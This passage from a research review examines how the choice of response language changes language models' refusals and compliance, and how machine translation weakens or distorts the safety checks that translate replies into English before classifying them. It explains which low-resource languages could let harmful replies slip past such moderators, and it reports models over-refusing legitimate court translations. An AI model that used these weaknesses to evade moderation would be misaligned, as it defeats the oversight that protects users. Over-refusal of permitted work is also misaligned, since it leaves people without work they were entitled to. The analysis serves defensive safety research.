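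A model may refuse more often in one response language than in another, even when it writes both well. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, asked models to translate passages from Swiss criminal rulings, many of them about sexual offences. Courts have a legitimate need for such translations, so every refusal was a mistake. Llama 3.3 refused 1.9 per cent of translations into German and 13.6 per cent into French. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS refused most often when writing Italian, and Qwen3 never refused. The researchers attribute the differences to uneven safety training, since no single language made every model more cautious. An attacker would therefore have to test several languages on each model to find one that works.

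On harmless tasks, the response language mostly affects the quality of the answer. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on all 27 combinations of instruction, content and response language in English, Spanish and Chinese. The response language mattered most, and changing it alone lowered performance about as much as using a different language for all three. This is partly a result of the scoring, which counted an answer as a success only if it was in the right language. For example, a Chinese answer containing the English words "Room 327" failed.

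Someone who asks in English for a reply in another language may also get a less detailed and less usable answer. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen and Tieu (2026) put 68 ordinary questions to five models in English and Norwegian. Norwegian answers were 41 per cent shorter when the question was in English than when it was in Norwegian. English answers were 37 per cent shorter when the question was in Norwegian, so the mismatch between the two languages seems to be responsible.

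Telling a model to answer in another language may also change the language it reasons in. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas in English and Chinese, and found that switching the reasoning language changed their judgements about twice as much as switching the language of the question.

### From web pages to a chatbot

Nawal and colleagues' result is hard to apply to an ordinary chatbot, mainly because the page was in the foreign language under both instructions. A model answering in that language could copy or paraphrase the page, whereas a model answering in English had to translate it. The researchers never gave a model an English request and an English page and told it to answer in another language, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of writing in Chinese from the effect of matching the page's language.

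The page also supplied the harmful information. A chatbot answering from memory would have to know the material and compose it in the chosen language, which should make unusable answers more common. In 80 of the 296 behaviours, the harm is reproducing copyrighted text, which a model can do by repeating the page. The researchers also put the language instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes. Someone using a public chatbot would normally have to put it in the request, where a model may treat it differently.

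Developers have since released stronger models than the four commercial ones. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test that varies the language of the request, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 in all four languages, including English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Nawal and colleagues also tested, scored 0.65 in English and averaged 0.53 across all four languages, or about 0.49 across the other three. The perfect scores make a large rise in compliance less likely for the newest models, but the test did not include instructions to answer in a different language from the request.

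### Compliance rises where translation works best

Commercial models became clearly more compliant when told to answer in Chinese and Hindi, which machine translators generally handle well. In Igbo and Swahili, where a moderator is more likely to depend on a poor translation, the average rise was too small to distinguish from chance. If this pattern holds outside the retrieval setting, attackers would tend to gain less compliance in the languages that translate poorly. However, GPT-4.1 pulled down the average for Igbo and Swahili, and answers in Igbo, considered separately, did become more harmful, so this tendency has exceptions.

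If poor translation greatly lowers the recall of a back-translating check, an attacker would gain far more from the bad translation than from a more compliant model. Suppose, using invented recall figures, that the check catches 95 per cent of harmful replies in English, Chinese and Hindi, but only 80 per cent in Igbo and Swahili, which translate worse. With the commercial models' paired rates, moving from English to Chinese or Hindi would raise the number of harmful replies that get through from 2.6 to 3.2 per 100 answers. Moving from English to Igbo or Swahili would raise it from 2.4 to 10.0, and almost none of that increase would come from the model's greater willingness to help.

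## What machine translation does to harmful text

Machine translation can remove harmful content from a reply, sometimes because the translator has a weak grasp of the language and sometimes because of safety training. A language model that works as a translator may avoid writing offensive English even when it understands the original.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a message that will frighten a teammate into quitting, and the chatbot writes it in a low-resource language. An accurate English translation would be "Nobody wants you on the team, you donkey. Quit by Friday or I'll tell everyone your secret." A competent classifier should flag that as bullying. The table lists what the classifier might receive instead.

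| Failure | English text that reaches the classifier | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Translator refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't translate abusive messages." | Safety training |
| Softening | "The team may not be right for you. Please consider leaving by Friday, or I may have to mention your secret." | Safety training, or a habit of writing polite standard prose |
| Omission | "Nobody wants you on the team. Quit by Friday." | Either safety training or weak language ability |
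| Repetition | "Nobody wants nobody wants nobody wants nobody wants" | Weak language ability |
| Invention | "The team will meet on Friday to choose a captain." | Weak language ability |
| Literal rendering | "Nobody wants you on the team, you donkey. Quit by Friday or I'll open your basket." | Weak language ability |

The last row supposes that "to open someone's basket" is the language's idiom for revealing a secret. The insult survives, but the threat disappears.

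When a translator drops a threat, the cause is often unclear from the English alone. The translator may do this because it can't translate the idiom, or because its training makes it less likely to output threats. Testing it on harmless text of similar difficulty can help distinguish the two, since a weak translator will make mistakes there too.

Translation researchers count it as an error when a system drops harmful content from the source text. According to *No Language Left Behind*, a reliable general-purpose system should translate any content adequately, including toxic language. *ReSeTOX* (2023), which describes a method for reducing the toxicity that translation systems add, calls both added and deleted toxicity "a significant mistake" when the purpose is to represent the source faithfully.

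### Translators that object to the text

Unlike conventional translation systems, general-purpose language models are trained to decline certain requests. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) tested how several models translated social media posts, mostly between English and French. Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate up to 3 per cent of the posts in a dataset, and up to 8 per cent when instructed to preserve profanity, among other things. Tower-7B, a model tuned for translation, did not show this behaviour.

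Gemma-2-9B tended to soften profanity. One French post used a vulgar expression to complain about a painful start to the day, and Gemma translated it as "a rough awakening". When instructed to keep the profanity, it produced a swear word. The two translations scored 72.7 and 73.0 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, a difference the researchers regard as negligible. This is only one sentence, but it shows how a translator could score well on a standard quality test while removing what a moderator needs to see. The instructions also sometimes led Gemma to invent swear words.

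*Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) reports that safety filters in language models often sanitise offensive expressions. The paper presents a two-stage process for translating Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, in which people help guide the model. Human evaluators found that the translations preserved both the meaning and the harmful tone.

For the Swiss study described above, Wuhrmann and colleagues started from more than 15,000 court rulings and selected the 100 most severe passages from a pool of 648. They had five open models translate each passage between German, French, Italian and English, repeating every request three times. Three other language models judged whether each output was a refusal and whether it carried a disclaimer (a warning or caveat about the content). The table gives the percentages for translation. The study breaks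 disclaimers down by output language only for the three models that added them.

| Model | Refused | Added a disclaimer | Added a disclaimer when writing English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4 | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2 | 8.1 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2 | 26.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column matters most for back-translation, which always produces English. All three models that added disclaimers did so most often in English. A disclaimer doesn't remove anything from the passage, but it could affect whether a classifier flags the output. A note that calls the text horrific could make a flag more likely, whereas a note that offers support to victims might make the output look responsible. The researchers did not run a safety classifier on the translations.

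Llama and GPT-OSS also refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage rather than the language they were translating into. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS, so an operator translating into English can expect fewer refusals with an English instruction. About 27 per cent of the variation in whether a model refused or added a disclaimer came from differences between repeated runs of the same request, so a moderator might be able to read a reply on one attempt but not on the next.

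The study provides little evidence on softening because Wuhrmann and colleagues dropped their measure of whether models sanitised the passages after the judges could not score it consistently. The researchers also chose the worst passages they could find, so the rates do not describe everyday court work, let alone ordinary chatbot replies.

### Models that translate harmful text anyway

Other evidence suggests that language models often translate harmful material when asked. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts, averaging about 311 tokens, and asked them to perform nine ordinary tasks, such as summarizing the text or translating it into traditional Chinese. An uncensored model had written the texts, and OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged every one. On average,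 the same tool flagged 51.2 per cent of the translations, a higher share than for any other task.

The other 48.8 per cent of outputs, which the tool did not flag, may include refusals, softened translations, and faithful translations that the tool did not detect as harmful in Chinese. The models may therefore have translated more than half of the texts faithfully.

This result conflicts less with the court study than it appears to, because even on the most severe rulings, no model refused more than 7 per cent of translations. Both studies also found large differences between models. Across all nine tasks, Chu and colleagues' tool flagged 4.3 per cent of Llama 3's outputs and 43.8 per cent of Qwen3's. Newer models were not consistently more reluctant, as the tool flagged 35.5 per cent of outputs from GPT-5.2 and 21.7 per cent from the older GPT-4 Turbo.

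The number of flagged outputs also varied by subject. Each text could produce up to nine, one per task. Texts containing graphic violence averaged 4.8, while hate speech averaged only 0.9. If this pattern holds for translation alone, studies of insults may overstate how often a translator would refuse other kinds of harmful text.

Chu and colleagues regard language models' willingness to translate harmful text as a flaw. They point out that the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires its members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, and they want language models to show similar judgement. But a moderator needs a model that will translate harmful text, because the classifier can flag the text only once it is in English. If developers followed this advice for all uses, a general-purpose model would work less well in a translate-then-moderate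 pipeline.

### Translators that misunderstand the text

An operator can avoid most refusals by using a conventional translator, but this doesn't fix errors that come from a weak grasp of the language. Slang and informal spelling cause such errors even in French. One post in Nishimwe and colleagues' data asked someone called Thomas to leave his girlfriend, with "please" spelled roughly as it sounds. Gemma translated the word as "stopped", which turned the plea into a statement about Thomas. More detailed instructions did not correct the error. When the researchers prompted Gemma to preserve drawn-out spellings, it sometimes repeated a character indefinitely.

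Gemma and Llama also tended to omit the usernames at the start of a post, which matters when the post is harassment because the usernames identify the target.

Some losses have no simple fix because English lacks a matching expression. *Translate, then Detect* notes that slurs and taboos often have no direct equivalent in another language, which makes toxicity harder to translate than plainer meanings. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge the same risk in their training data. They told the translating model to preserve meaning and tone however sensitive the text was, but still expected that lost cultural cues could change how toxic a text appeared. In the invented message, the word translated as "donkey" may be a grave insult in the original language but only a mild tease in English.

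Machine translation can break down completely in less-resourced languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes translating English training data and finding repetition in more than 27 per cent of one provider's Yoruba output. Some models translated the instructions instead of the text, and others returned only a word or two, such as "None". These translations were from English, whereas a moderator translates into English. Writing fluent Yoruba is probably harder for a language model than reading it, so repetition may be less common in a moderator's translations. But misreadings are a particular risk when the source is the weaker language.

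### Toxicity that translation adds

Machine translation can also make the reverse error, adding toxicity that is absent from the original. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with the No Language Left Behind model. The sentences followed templates such as "I am a disabled parent", and none contained a word from the researchers' list of toxic English terms. The researchers then searched the translations for toxic words in each target language.

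The share of translations with such a word ranged from 0 to 5 per cent, and was below 1 per cent in all but 13 languages. The upper limit is partly due to the method, because the researchers had removed languages above 5 per cent, believing their word lists were faulty. Most of the worst-affected languages were low-resource, but the rate had almost no correlation with general translation quality (−0.06). Native speakers confirmed nearly all the detected cases in Spanish, French and Basque, but rejected 29 of 49 in simplified Chinese, where the listed words were harmless in context.

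The researchers distinguish toxic words that mistranslate something in the source, as when the model translated "gangly" with a Catalan word for "bastard", from hallucinations, which correspond to nothing in the source. To separate the two, they estimated how much each translated word depended on the source sentence and how much on the words the model had already written. About 46 per cent of the toxic words they examined depended enough on the source to suggest mistranslation, and the rest were more likely to be hallucinations.

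For a moderator, toxicity added by the translator mainly causes false alarms. If the translator turns "your gangly nephew" into "your bastard nephew", the classifier may block a harmless reply. The study's percentages do not measure how often this would happen, because the study translated out of English rather than into English.

Efforts to stop machine translation from adding toxicity could also make it lose more of the toxicity in the source, which helps an attacker. *ReSeTOX* adjusts a translator's internal calculations when it detects a toxic word that the source does not seem to justify. It reduced added toxicity by 57 per cent and kept 99.5 per cent of the translation quality. In the paper's examples, it sometimes found the correct word, sometimes chose one that did not fully convey the meaning, and sometimes deleted the toxic word. If such a system missed an insult in a low-resource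 language, it could treat the faithful English translation as added toxicity and weaken it.

### Which failures software can catch

HaloGuard's developers built a separate check for each problem they found in their training data. These checks give some idea of which failures an operator could detect automatically, although the developers were translating short requests (typically 51 tokens), not replies.

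The developers first noticed refusals when a model declined in Swahili and the pipeline stored its refusal as a harmless example, because a search for English refusal phrases had missed it. They replaced the search with a multilingual model that converts each text into a list of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings in any language. The system compares each translation with 16 standard refusals and discards it if the similarity exceeds 0.72. Real refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the two were easy to separate. The developers typically lost between 5 and 20 per cent of the harmful examples in a language to refusals, with higher losses in low-resource languages. These rates are mostly higher than those in the court study, perhaps because a harmful request can look like a request to the translator itself.

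Many of the replies that a moderator translates into English are refusals, because the chatbot has declined a harmful request in the user's language. A faithful translation of "I can't help with that" looks just like the translator's own refusal to translate. To tell them apart, the software would have to examine the original reply as well as the English.

Repetition is easier to detect. HaloGuard's filter discards a translation of eight or more words if fewer than 40 per cent of its words are distinct, or if any pair of adjacent words occurs at least four times. In a trial covering five languages, it caught every looping output the developers had observed, with no false alarms in Tamil, Czech or Greek.

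To catch softened translations, the developers used a second language model as a verifier, which compared the translation of each harmful request with the English source. It rejected translations that weakened or hedged the request, removed details or reduced it to a summary. In a small Amharic trial, the verifier rejected 29 of 30 translations that the refusal check and a manual review had found accurate. The developers concluded that current models could not reliably judge such translations and switched the verifier off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

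They still had filters for refusals and repetition in those three languages, but neither filter can detect a fluent translation that has lost the original's force. An operator who tried to verify back-translations would probably face the same problem, since a model that cannot judge a translation from English into Amharic is unlikely to be much better at judging one from Amharic into English.

### Whether translating first still helps

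Despite these failures, translating first often helped in *Translate, then Detect*, the most direct comparison with classifying the original text. The researchers assembled ten collections of social media posts and online comments in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people. They tested 27 pipelines, built from five translation systems and nine classifiers, and compared three arrangements:

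- a classifier that reads the original text and had training data from the same collection (a matched classifier)
- a classifier that reads the original text but had different training data (an unmatched classifier)
- a translator followed by a classifier that reads English

Each score is an AUC, the probability that a pipeline gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect pipeline scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the best result for each arrangement, with languages ordered by how much web text they have in FineWeb-2. A dash means no such classifier was available.

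| Language | Documents (millions) | Unmatched | Translated | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| German | 427.7 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| French | 332.6 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 219.1 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 189.9 | 0.69 | 0.79 | – |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Arabic | 57.8 | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
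| Ukrainian | 47.6 | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| Thai | 35.9 | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
| Hindi | 20.6 | 0.46 | 0.44 | – |
| Hebrew | 13.6 | 0.44 | 0.44 | – |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 | – |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | 0.45 | – |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |
| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The 13 wins in 16 languages mentioned earlier were against the unmatched classifier. Translation also beat the matched classifier in three of seven languages. Some of that success comes from selection, because the translated pipelines could combine any translator with any English classifier, and the table shows only the best combination. When the researchers used the same classifier with and without translation, the translated version did better in 12 of the 16 languages.

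Four of translation's 13 wins mean very little. In Tamil, Malayalam, Telugu and Kannada, both arrangements did worse than guessing. These languages share a collection with Hindi, which also scored below 0.5, so the data may not suit the classifiers, or the labels may be reversed. If they are reversed, each score should be 1 minus the figure shown, and the four wins become losses. Excluding the six languages where both scores are below 0.5, translation won in nine of the remaining ten. That is good evidence for translating Portuguese or Ukrainian, but little evidence about the languages an attacker would choose.

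The researchers also kept one English classifier and one multilingual classifier constant to see when translation helped most. For all four translators they compared, the benefit grew with the amount of web text in a language. Amharic is an exception, with the least web text and the highest score in the table. The benefit also grew with measured translation quality. The researchers warn that translation could widen the gap between well-resourced languages and the rest.

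Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B further on translation to make it refuse fewer translation requests. An automatic detector then flagged fewer refusals in every language, but it had overcounted refusals in Levantine Arabic before the training. Only 40 per cent of the flagged outputs that people checked in that language were real refusals.

The retrained translator refused less often, but it raised the AUC in only 11 of 17 languages. Most of the gains were in high-resource languages, and detection could get worse in low-resource ones. The extra training may have improved translation mainly in widely used languages. Some refusals may also have helped detection by accident, if a sentence such as "I can't translate hate speech" itself received a high toxicity score.

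Llama 3.1 8B judged the translations less accurately than a conventional English classifier did for six of seven low-resource languages, though a stronger language model might well do better.

### From insults to instructions

Most of this evidence concerns insults in social media posts or short harmful requests. A harmful reply from a chatbot is often a long procedure, and its danger lies in specifics such as quantities, names and the order of the steps. Chu and colleagues' texts are the closest to such replies, but they were translated from English into Chinese, and nobody checked which details the translations kept. The court passages are also long, but they describe crimes without explaining how to commit them.

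Procedures may be easier to moderate than insults in one respect, because a procedure gives the classifier many sentences to work with, while an insult can depend on a single word. For example, if the translator omits one step from a reply explaining how to turn back a car's odometer and deceive the buyer, the purpose is still obvious.

Translation errors also affect the moderator and the user differently. *No Language Left Behind* lists reversals of meaning and mistranslated numbers, units, names and genders among catastrophic errors. If a translation of instructions for odometer fraud gives the new reading as 6,000 instead of 60,000, a person following it will set the mileage absurdly low, but the classifier's verdict should not change. A reversal of meaning can hide the fraud from the classifier. If "don't tell the buyer about the mileage" becomes "tell the buyer about the mileage", and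 "turn back" becomes "check", the classifier receives sensible advice on selling a car, although the original instructions still work for anyone who can read them.

Chu and colleagues found that detection rates for four safety filters fell by at least 25 percentage points when harmful text appeared alongside a longer harmless passage. A translator that softened only the harmful sentences in a long reply would leave the filter even less harmful text to detect. To measure what translation removes, researchers would need harmful replies that models wrote in low-resource languages, and native speakers to mark the dangerous details before and after translation. Comparing a classifier's verdicts on the original and the translation is easier, but it can miss lost details that don't change the verdict.

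## How often translation changes the safety verdict

The operator's software acts only on the classifier's label, so a poor translation affects the check only if it changes that label. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to compare the labels a text receives before and after translation.

### Three verdicts on one reply

An ideal test would start with replies that models wrote in a low-resource language. A classifier would label each reply in the original and again in English translation, and native speakers would label the original. The table shows how to interpret cases where the classifier's two verdicts differ.

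| Native speakers | Classifier on the original | Classifier on the translation | Likely effect of translating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Unsafe | Safe | Hid the harm |
| Harmless | Unsafe | Safe | Removed a false alarm |
| Harmful | Safe | Unsafe | Exposed harm that the classifier had missed |
| Harmless | Safe | Unsafe | Caused a false alarm |

Without the native speakers' judgments, the first two rows look the same, and so do the last two, so a researcher who sees a verdict change from unsafe to safe cannot tell whether translation caused a miss or corrected a mistake.

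*Translate, then Detect* collects all three kinds of verdict on social media posts, but its AUC scores don't show how many labels change. None of the studies below collects all three on the same chatbot replies, though several collect two.

### Chatbot replies judged twice

The most direct evidence comes from Nawal and colleagues, who took samples of replies in four lower-resource languages from their web-page experiments and translated them into English with a No Language Left Behind model. GPT-4o then scored the translations by the same rules it had used for the originals. The researchers chose the samples so that GPT-4o had originally labelled about half of the replies harmful.

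In the table, "request" means the user wrote in the language shown, and "instruction" means the user wrote in English and the model had to answer in that language. The counts in the last two columns follow from the published percentages.

| Source of the reply's language | Language | Verdicts that matched (%) | Harmful replies that became safe | Safe replies that became harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
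| Request | Igbo | 72.4 | 14 of 76 | 31 of 87 |
| Request | Swahili | 83.1 | 7 of 76 | 18 of 72 |
| Request | Lao | 82.7 | 3 of 37 | 10 of 38 |
| Request | Haitian Creole | 94.7 | 1 of 37 | 3 of 39 |
| Instruction | Igbo | 85.8 | 4 of 81 | 20 of 88 |
| Instruction | Swahili | 90.1 | 9 of 85 | 8 of 86 |

Across the six samples, translation made 38 of 392 harmful replies safe (about 10 per cent) and 90 of 410 safe replies harmful (about 22 per cent). The shift towards harm was statistically significant in both Igbo samples and in the Swahili replies to translated requests. No sample shifted significantly towards safety.

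This seems to suggest that translation helps moderators more than attackers. GPT-4o probably understands English better than Igbo, so it may have found harm in the translations that it had overlooked in the originals. But the translator may also have turned broken Igbo into fluent English that looked like a real answer. Small models produced a lot of unusable Igbo, so this could have happened often. Without native speakers' verdicts, the study cannot show which explanation is right.

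Many of the changed verdicts concerned milder cases. A score of 3 out of 5, the lowest that counted as harmful, covers replies that engage with a harmful request without taking precautions. When only scores of 4 or 5 counted as harmful, agreement in the Igbo and Swahili samples rose from 72.4–90.1 per cent to 89.9–94.6 per cent. Part of that rise may be because verdicts are more likely to match by chance when most replies count as safe.

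The choice of translator also affected the verdicts. The researchers translated 312 of the Igbo and Swahili replies again with Microsoft's translator. For Igbo replies to translated requests, GPT-4o gave the two English versions the same verdict only 72.6 per cent of the time. Its verdicts on Microsoft's version matched its verdicts on the Igbo originals at the same rate. Switching translators could therefore change about as many verdicts on Igbo replies as starting to translate them.

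Verdicts were more stable when GPT-4.1 translated 1,448 Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili replies from the four commercial models. GPT-4o gave the same verdict before and after translation for 95.3 per cent of the replies, and the share it labelled harmful fell from 57.4 to 56.3 per cent. These figures imply that about 42 of the 831 replies first labelled harmful (5 per cent) were labelled safe after translation, while about 26 changed from safe to harmful.

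Agreement was close to 95 per cent even in Igbo. GPT-4.1 may translate Igbo better than the No Language Left Behind model does, and the commercial models probably also write clearer Igbo than the small models in the earlier samples. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but the high agreement is encouraging for an operator who can afford a strong translator.

Changing the judge can change more verdicts than translating the reply. GPT-5.5 scored the same 1,448 replies in their original languages, along with the models' matching English replies. Its verdicts differed from GPT-4o's on 6.7 per cent of them, while translating the replies with GPT-4.1 changed 4.7 per cent of verdicts. In the lower-resource languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts differed from GPT-4o's on 13.6 per cent of replies in Swahili, the lowest rate, to 27.3 per cent in Lao, the highest. In most of those cases,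 only GPT-4o rated the reply harmful. GPT-4o may therefore have wrongly flagged the originals of some of the 38 replies that were rated safe after translation.

In these tests, GPT-4o also received the harmful request alongside each reply, as an exchange classifier would, so it could use the request to interpret a vague translation. Many moderators lack this context, and a classifier that receives only the reply might miss more than the 5 to 10 per cent found here.

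### Averages can hide changes in individual verdicts

Other studies, which did not measure harm, have checked whether back-translation distorts their results. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues asked models whether a government was right to restrict people's rights in invented scenarios. They translated non-English answers into English, and a judge model rated each one on a five-point scale from strong rejection to strong endorsement.

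As a test of this method, another model, Gemma 3 27B, judged answers both in the original language and in English. The distribution of scores hardly changed for most languages, but scores for Zulu answers shifted towards endorsement and were more often at the extremes when Gemma judged them in English.

Samway and colleagues suggest that translation may have lost information. For example, if a Zulu answer accepts a curfew "only until the flood is over" and the translator drops that condition, a cautious endorsement becomes a strong one. The researchers' scenarios also lost more of their original wording when translated into Zulu and back than they did with any of the other six languages. Their average score on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the original, was 0.58 for Zulu and between 0.75 and 0.83 for the others.

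This comparison cannot show how many individual verdicts changed because it uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. If ten answers changed from rejection to endorsement and ten others did the reverse, the divergence would be zero.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) provides a measure for individual items. The study used harmless questions that sound dangerous to examine how much helpfulness models lose through safety training. A judge compared a safety-trained model's answers with those of a modified copy that was much less inclined to refuse. The researchers then translated the answers in 2,700 of these comparisons from Chinese, Korean and Thai into English, and had the same judge compare them again.

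Translation barely changed the safety-trained models' average score, which went from 0.587 to 0.581. But the correlation between individual comparisons' scores before and after translation was 0.78, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Many individual scores must therefore have changed in ways that cancelled out, although inconsistency in the judge could explain some of the changes.

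Yoon and colleagues reasonably conclude that judging in the original languages did not create the differences they found between languages. A moderator cannot rely on the same reassurance, because errors that cancel out in an average, such as blocking a harmless recipe and showing someone a threat, still affect individual users.

### Whether the translator or the judge was at fault

When a verdict changes, the translator may have altered the meaning, or the judge may have classified the same meaning differently in another language. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* tried to measure both effects. The researchers machine-translated English safety tests into 11 languages. Gemma-3-12B then labelled 1,213 of the English prompts and all their translations as harmful or benign, judging each version separately.

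Gemma gave 92.6 per cent of the translations the same label as their English source. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7 per cent benign in translation, ranging from 5.2 per cent in Russian to 8.6 per cent in Persian. When Gemma later compared each translation side by side with its English source, however, it classified only 0.3 per cent of the safety and conversation items as softened.

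Much of the gap probably comes from the judge, Gemma, which agreed with the tests' own labels on only 88.7 per cent of the English prompts, before any translation. On the translated prompts, it agreed with 85.2 to 88.4 per cent of the labels, a drop of at most 3.5 points. The researchers treat that drop as a rough indication of how many labels translation changes.

The verdicts changed mostly where harm was hard to judge. On StrongREJECT, a collection of plainly harmful requests, 99.2 per cent of the labels matched, compared with about 90 per cent on two collections that deliberately include borderline cases. A small change in wording is more likely to alter the verdict on a question about killing a computer process than on a request for help with a murder.

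The 0.3 per cent may be too low, though. Gemma had the English source when it checked for softening, so it may have filled in meaning that the translation expressed only weakly. A moderator does not have the English original. The researchers also warn that model judges tend to be lenient.

Neither figure measures how often a back-translating check misses harmful output, because the texts were requests and were translated into the other languages rather than from them. But the study does show that attributing every changed verdict to translation would be misleading.

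### Urdu posts with human labels

A larger comparison, from hate speech research, used text that people wrote themselves. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five language models label about 4,500 Urdu social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Some of the posts were in Latin letters or mixed with English. Each model then translated the posts into English, with instructions not to soften them, and labelled its own translations.

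The researchers report how often the label changed and how often a model labeled a post harmful in English but not in Urdu, which they call "missed in Urdu". The last column of the table is the difference between the two rates.

| Model | Label changed (%) | Harmful only in English (%) | All other changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.0 | 2.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
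| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3 | 6.5 | 20.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6 | 9.9 | 21.7 |

The middle column shows posts that a translating moderator would catch and a moderator reading Urdu would miss. An attacker would care about the opposite case, a post that looks harmful in Urdu but normal in English. The last column combines those posts with ones that only moved between "hateful" and "offensive", so at most 11.6 to 21.7 per cent of posts, depending on the model, lost their harmful label in translation. Kara-Isitt and colleagues observe that this happened more often with the two small open models, Llama and Qwen.

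As in Igbo, the choice of translator affected how often labels changed. On a subset of 125 posts, the three stronger models changed 12.0 to 15.2 per cent of their labels when given Google's translations, and 19.2 to 24.8 per cent when given translations from a small No Language Left Behind model. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the smaller system's weaker Urdu.

The posts already had labels from human annotators, so the study had what it needed for all three verdicts. But its two main measures compare the models' labels only with each other, so they don't show whether translation exposed real harm or created false alarms. The human labels may not be reliable enough to show this either. Annotators had marked as hateful 1,216 posts that all five models labeled normal in the original language. The researchers suspect that some of these human labels reflect the annotators' biases,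 and nobody has reviewed them.

### Grading replies through the same translation

Researchers who study unsafe replies often can't read languages such as Zulu or Bengali, so they translate the replies into English and have a person or a model grade the translations, as Deng and colleagues and Shen and colleagues did. If a moderator misses harm because of the translation, the researcher measuring the moderator's mistakes can miss it for the same reason.

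Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 200 replies in Swahili and native speakers would judge 100 of them harmful. Translation into English hides the harm in 20 of those 100. An English classifier flags 76 of the other 80 and none of the 20.

| | Graded by native speakers | Graded through the same translation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 | 80 |
| Harm rate | 50% | 40% |
| Caught by the check | 76 | 76 |
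| Apparent recall | 76% | 95% |

The researcher who relies on the translation reports that the model is safer and the check works better than they really do. The 20 replies that the translation damaged are missing from the check's list of misses because the researcher never counted them as harmful.

In the notation used earlier, *t* is the share of harmful replies whose meaning survives translation and *r* is the classifier's recall on those replies. If the classifier catches none of the rest, its true recall is *tr*, but grading through the same translation gives *r*. Here, *t* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.95, so true recall is 76 per cent. If *t* fell to 0.5, true recall would drop to 47.5 per cent while apparent recall stayed at 95 per cent. Grading through the same translation therefore cannot detect the loss of meaning that output-side evasion exploits.

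Using a different translator for grading would reveal some of the hidden harm, but two translators can make the same mistake, such as translating an idiom literally. Nawal and colleagues compared verdicts on the original and two translations, and all three matched for 60.3 to 85.5 per cent of the Igbo and Swahili replies. Such agreement shows that a label is stable, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not show the label is correct.

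Grading by translation can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three small open models with harmful requests in 18 languages. The researchers translated non-English replies into English because WildGuard, the guard model they used for grading, is less reliable in other languages. They counted an attack as successful whenever WildGuard did not label the reply a refusal.

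Under this rule, a translation that removes a reply's dangerous details does not lower the success rate, because the reply is still not a refusal. But a refusal garbled in translation may count as a success, and so may an answer unrelated to the request. The researchers excluded replies that were very short, were in an unexpected language, or had certain other faults, but those filters would not remove fluent but irrelevant answers.

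The attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 8 per cent in the high-resource languages and was 100 per cent in Yoruba. The true rate of useful harmful answers in Yoruba could be much lower. Ifebi and colleagues report that WildGuard's verdicts matched human judgements on every reply in a spot check, but this would rule out translation errors only if the reviewers read the replies in the original languages.

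The direction of the error therefore depends on what the grader looks for. If translation softens harmful content, a grader looking for that content will undercount it. A grader who looks only for refusals will overestimate compliance when translation garbles the refusals.

### What native speakers can add

Native speakers can check a safety verdict without relying on the translation. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language read every reply and independently recorded whether it was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether the model had understood the prompt.

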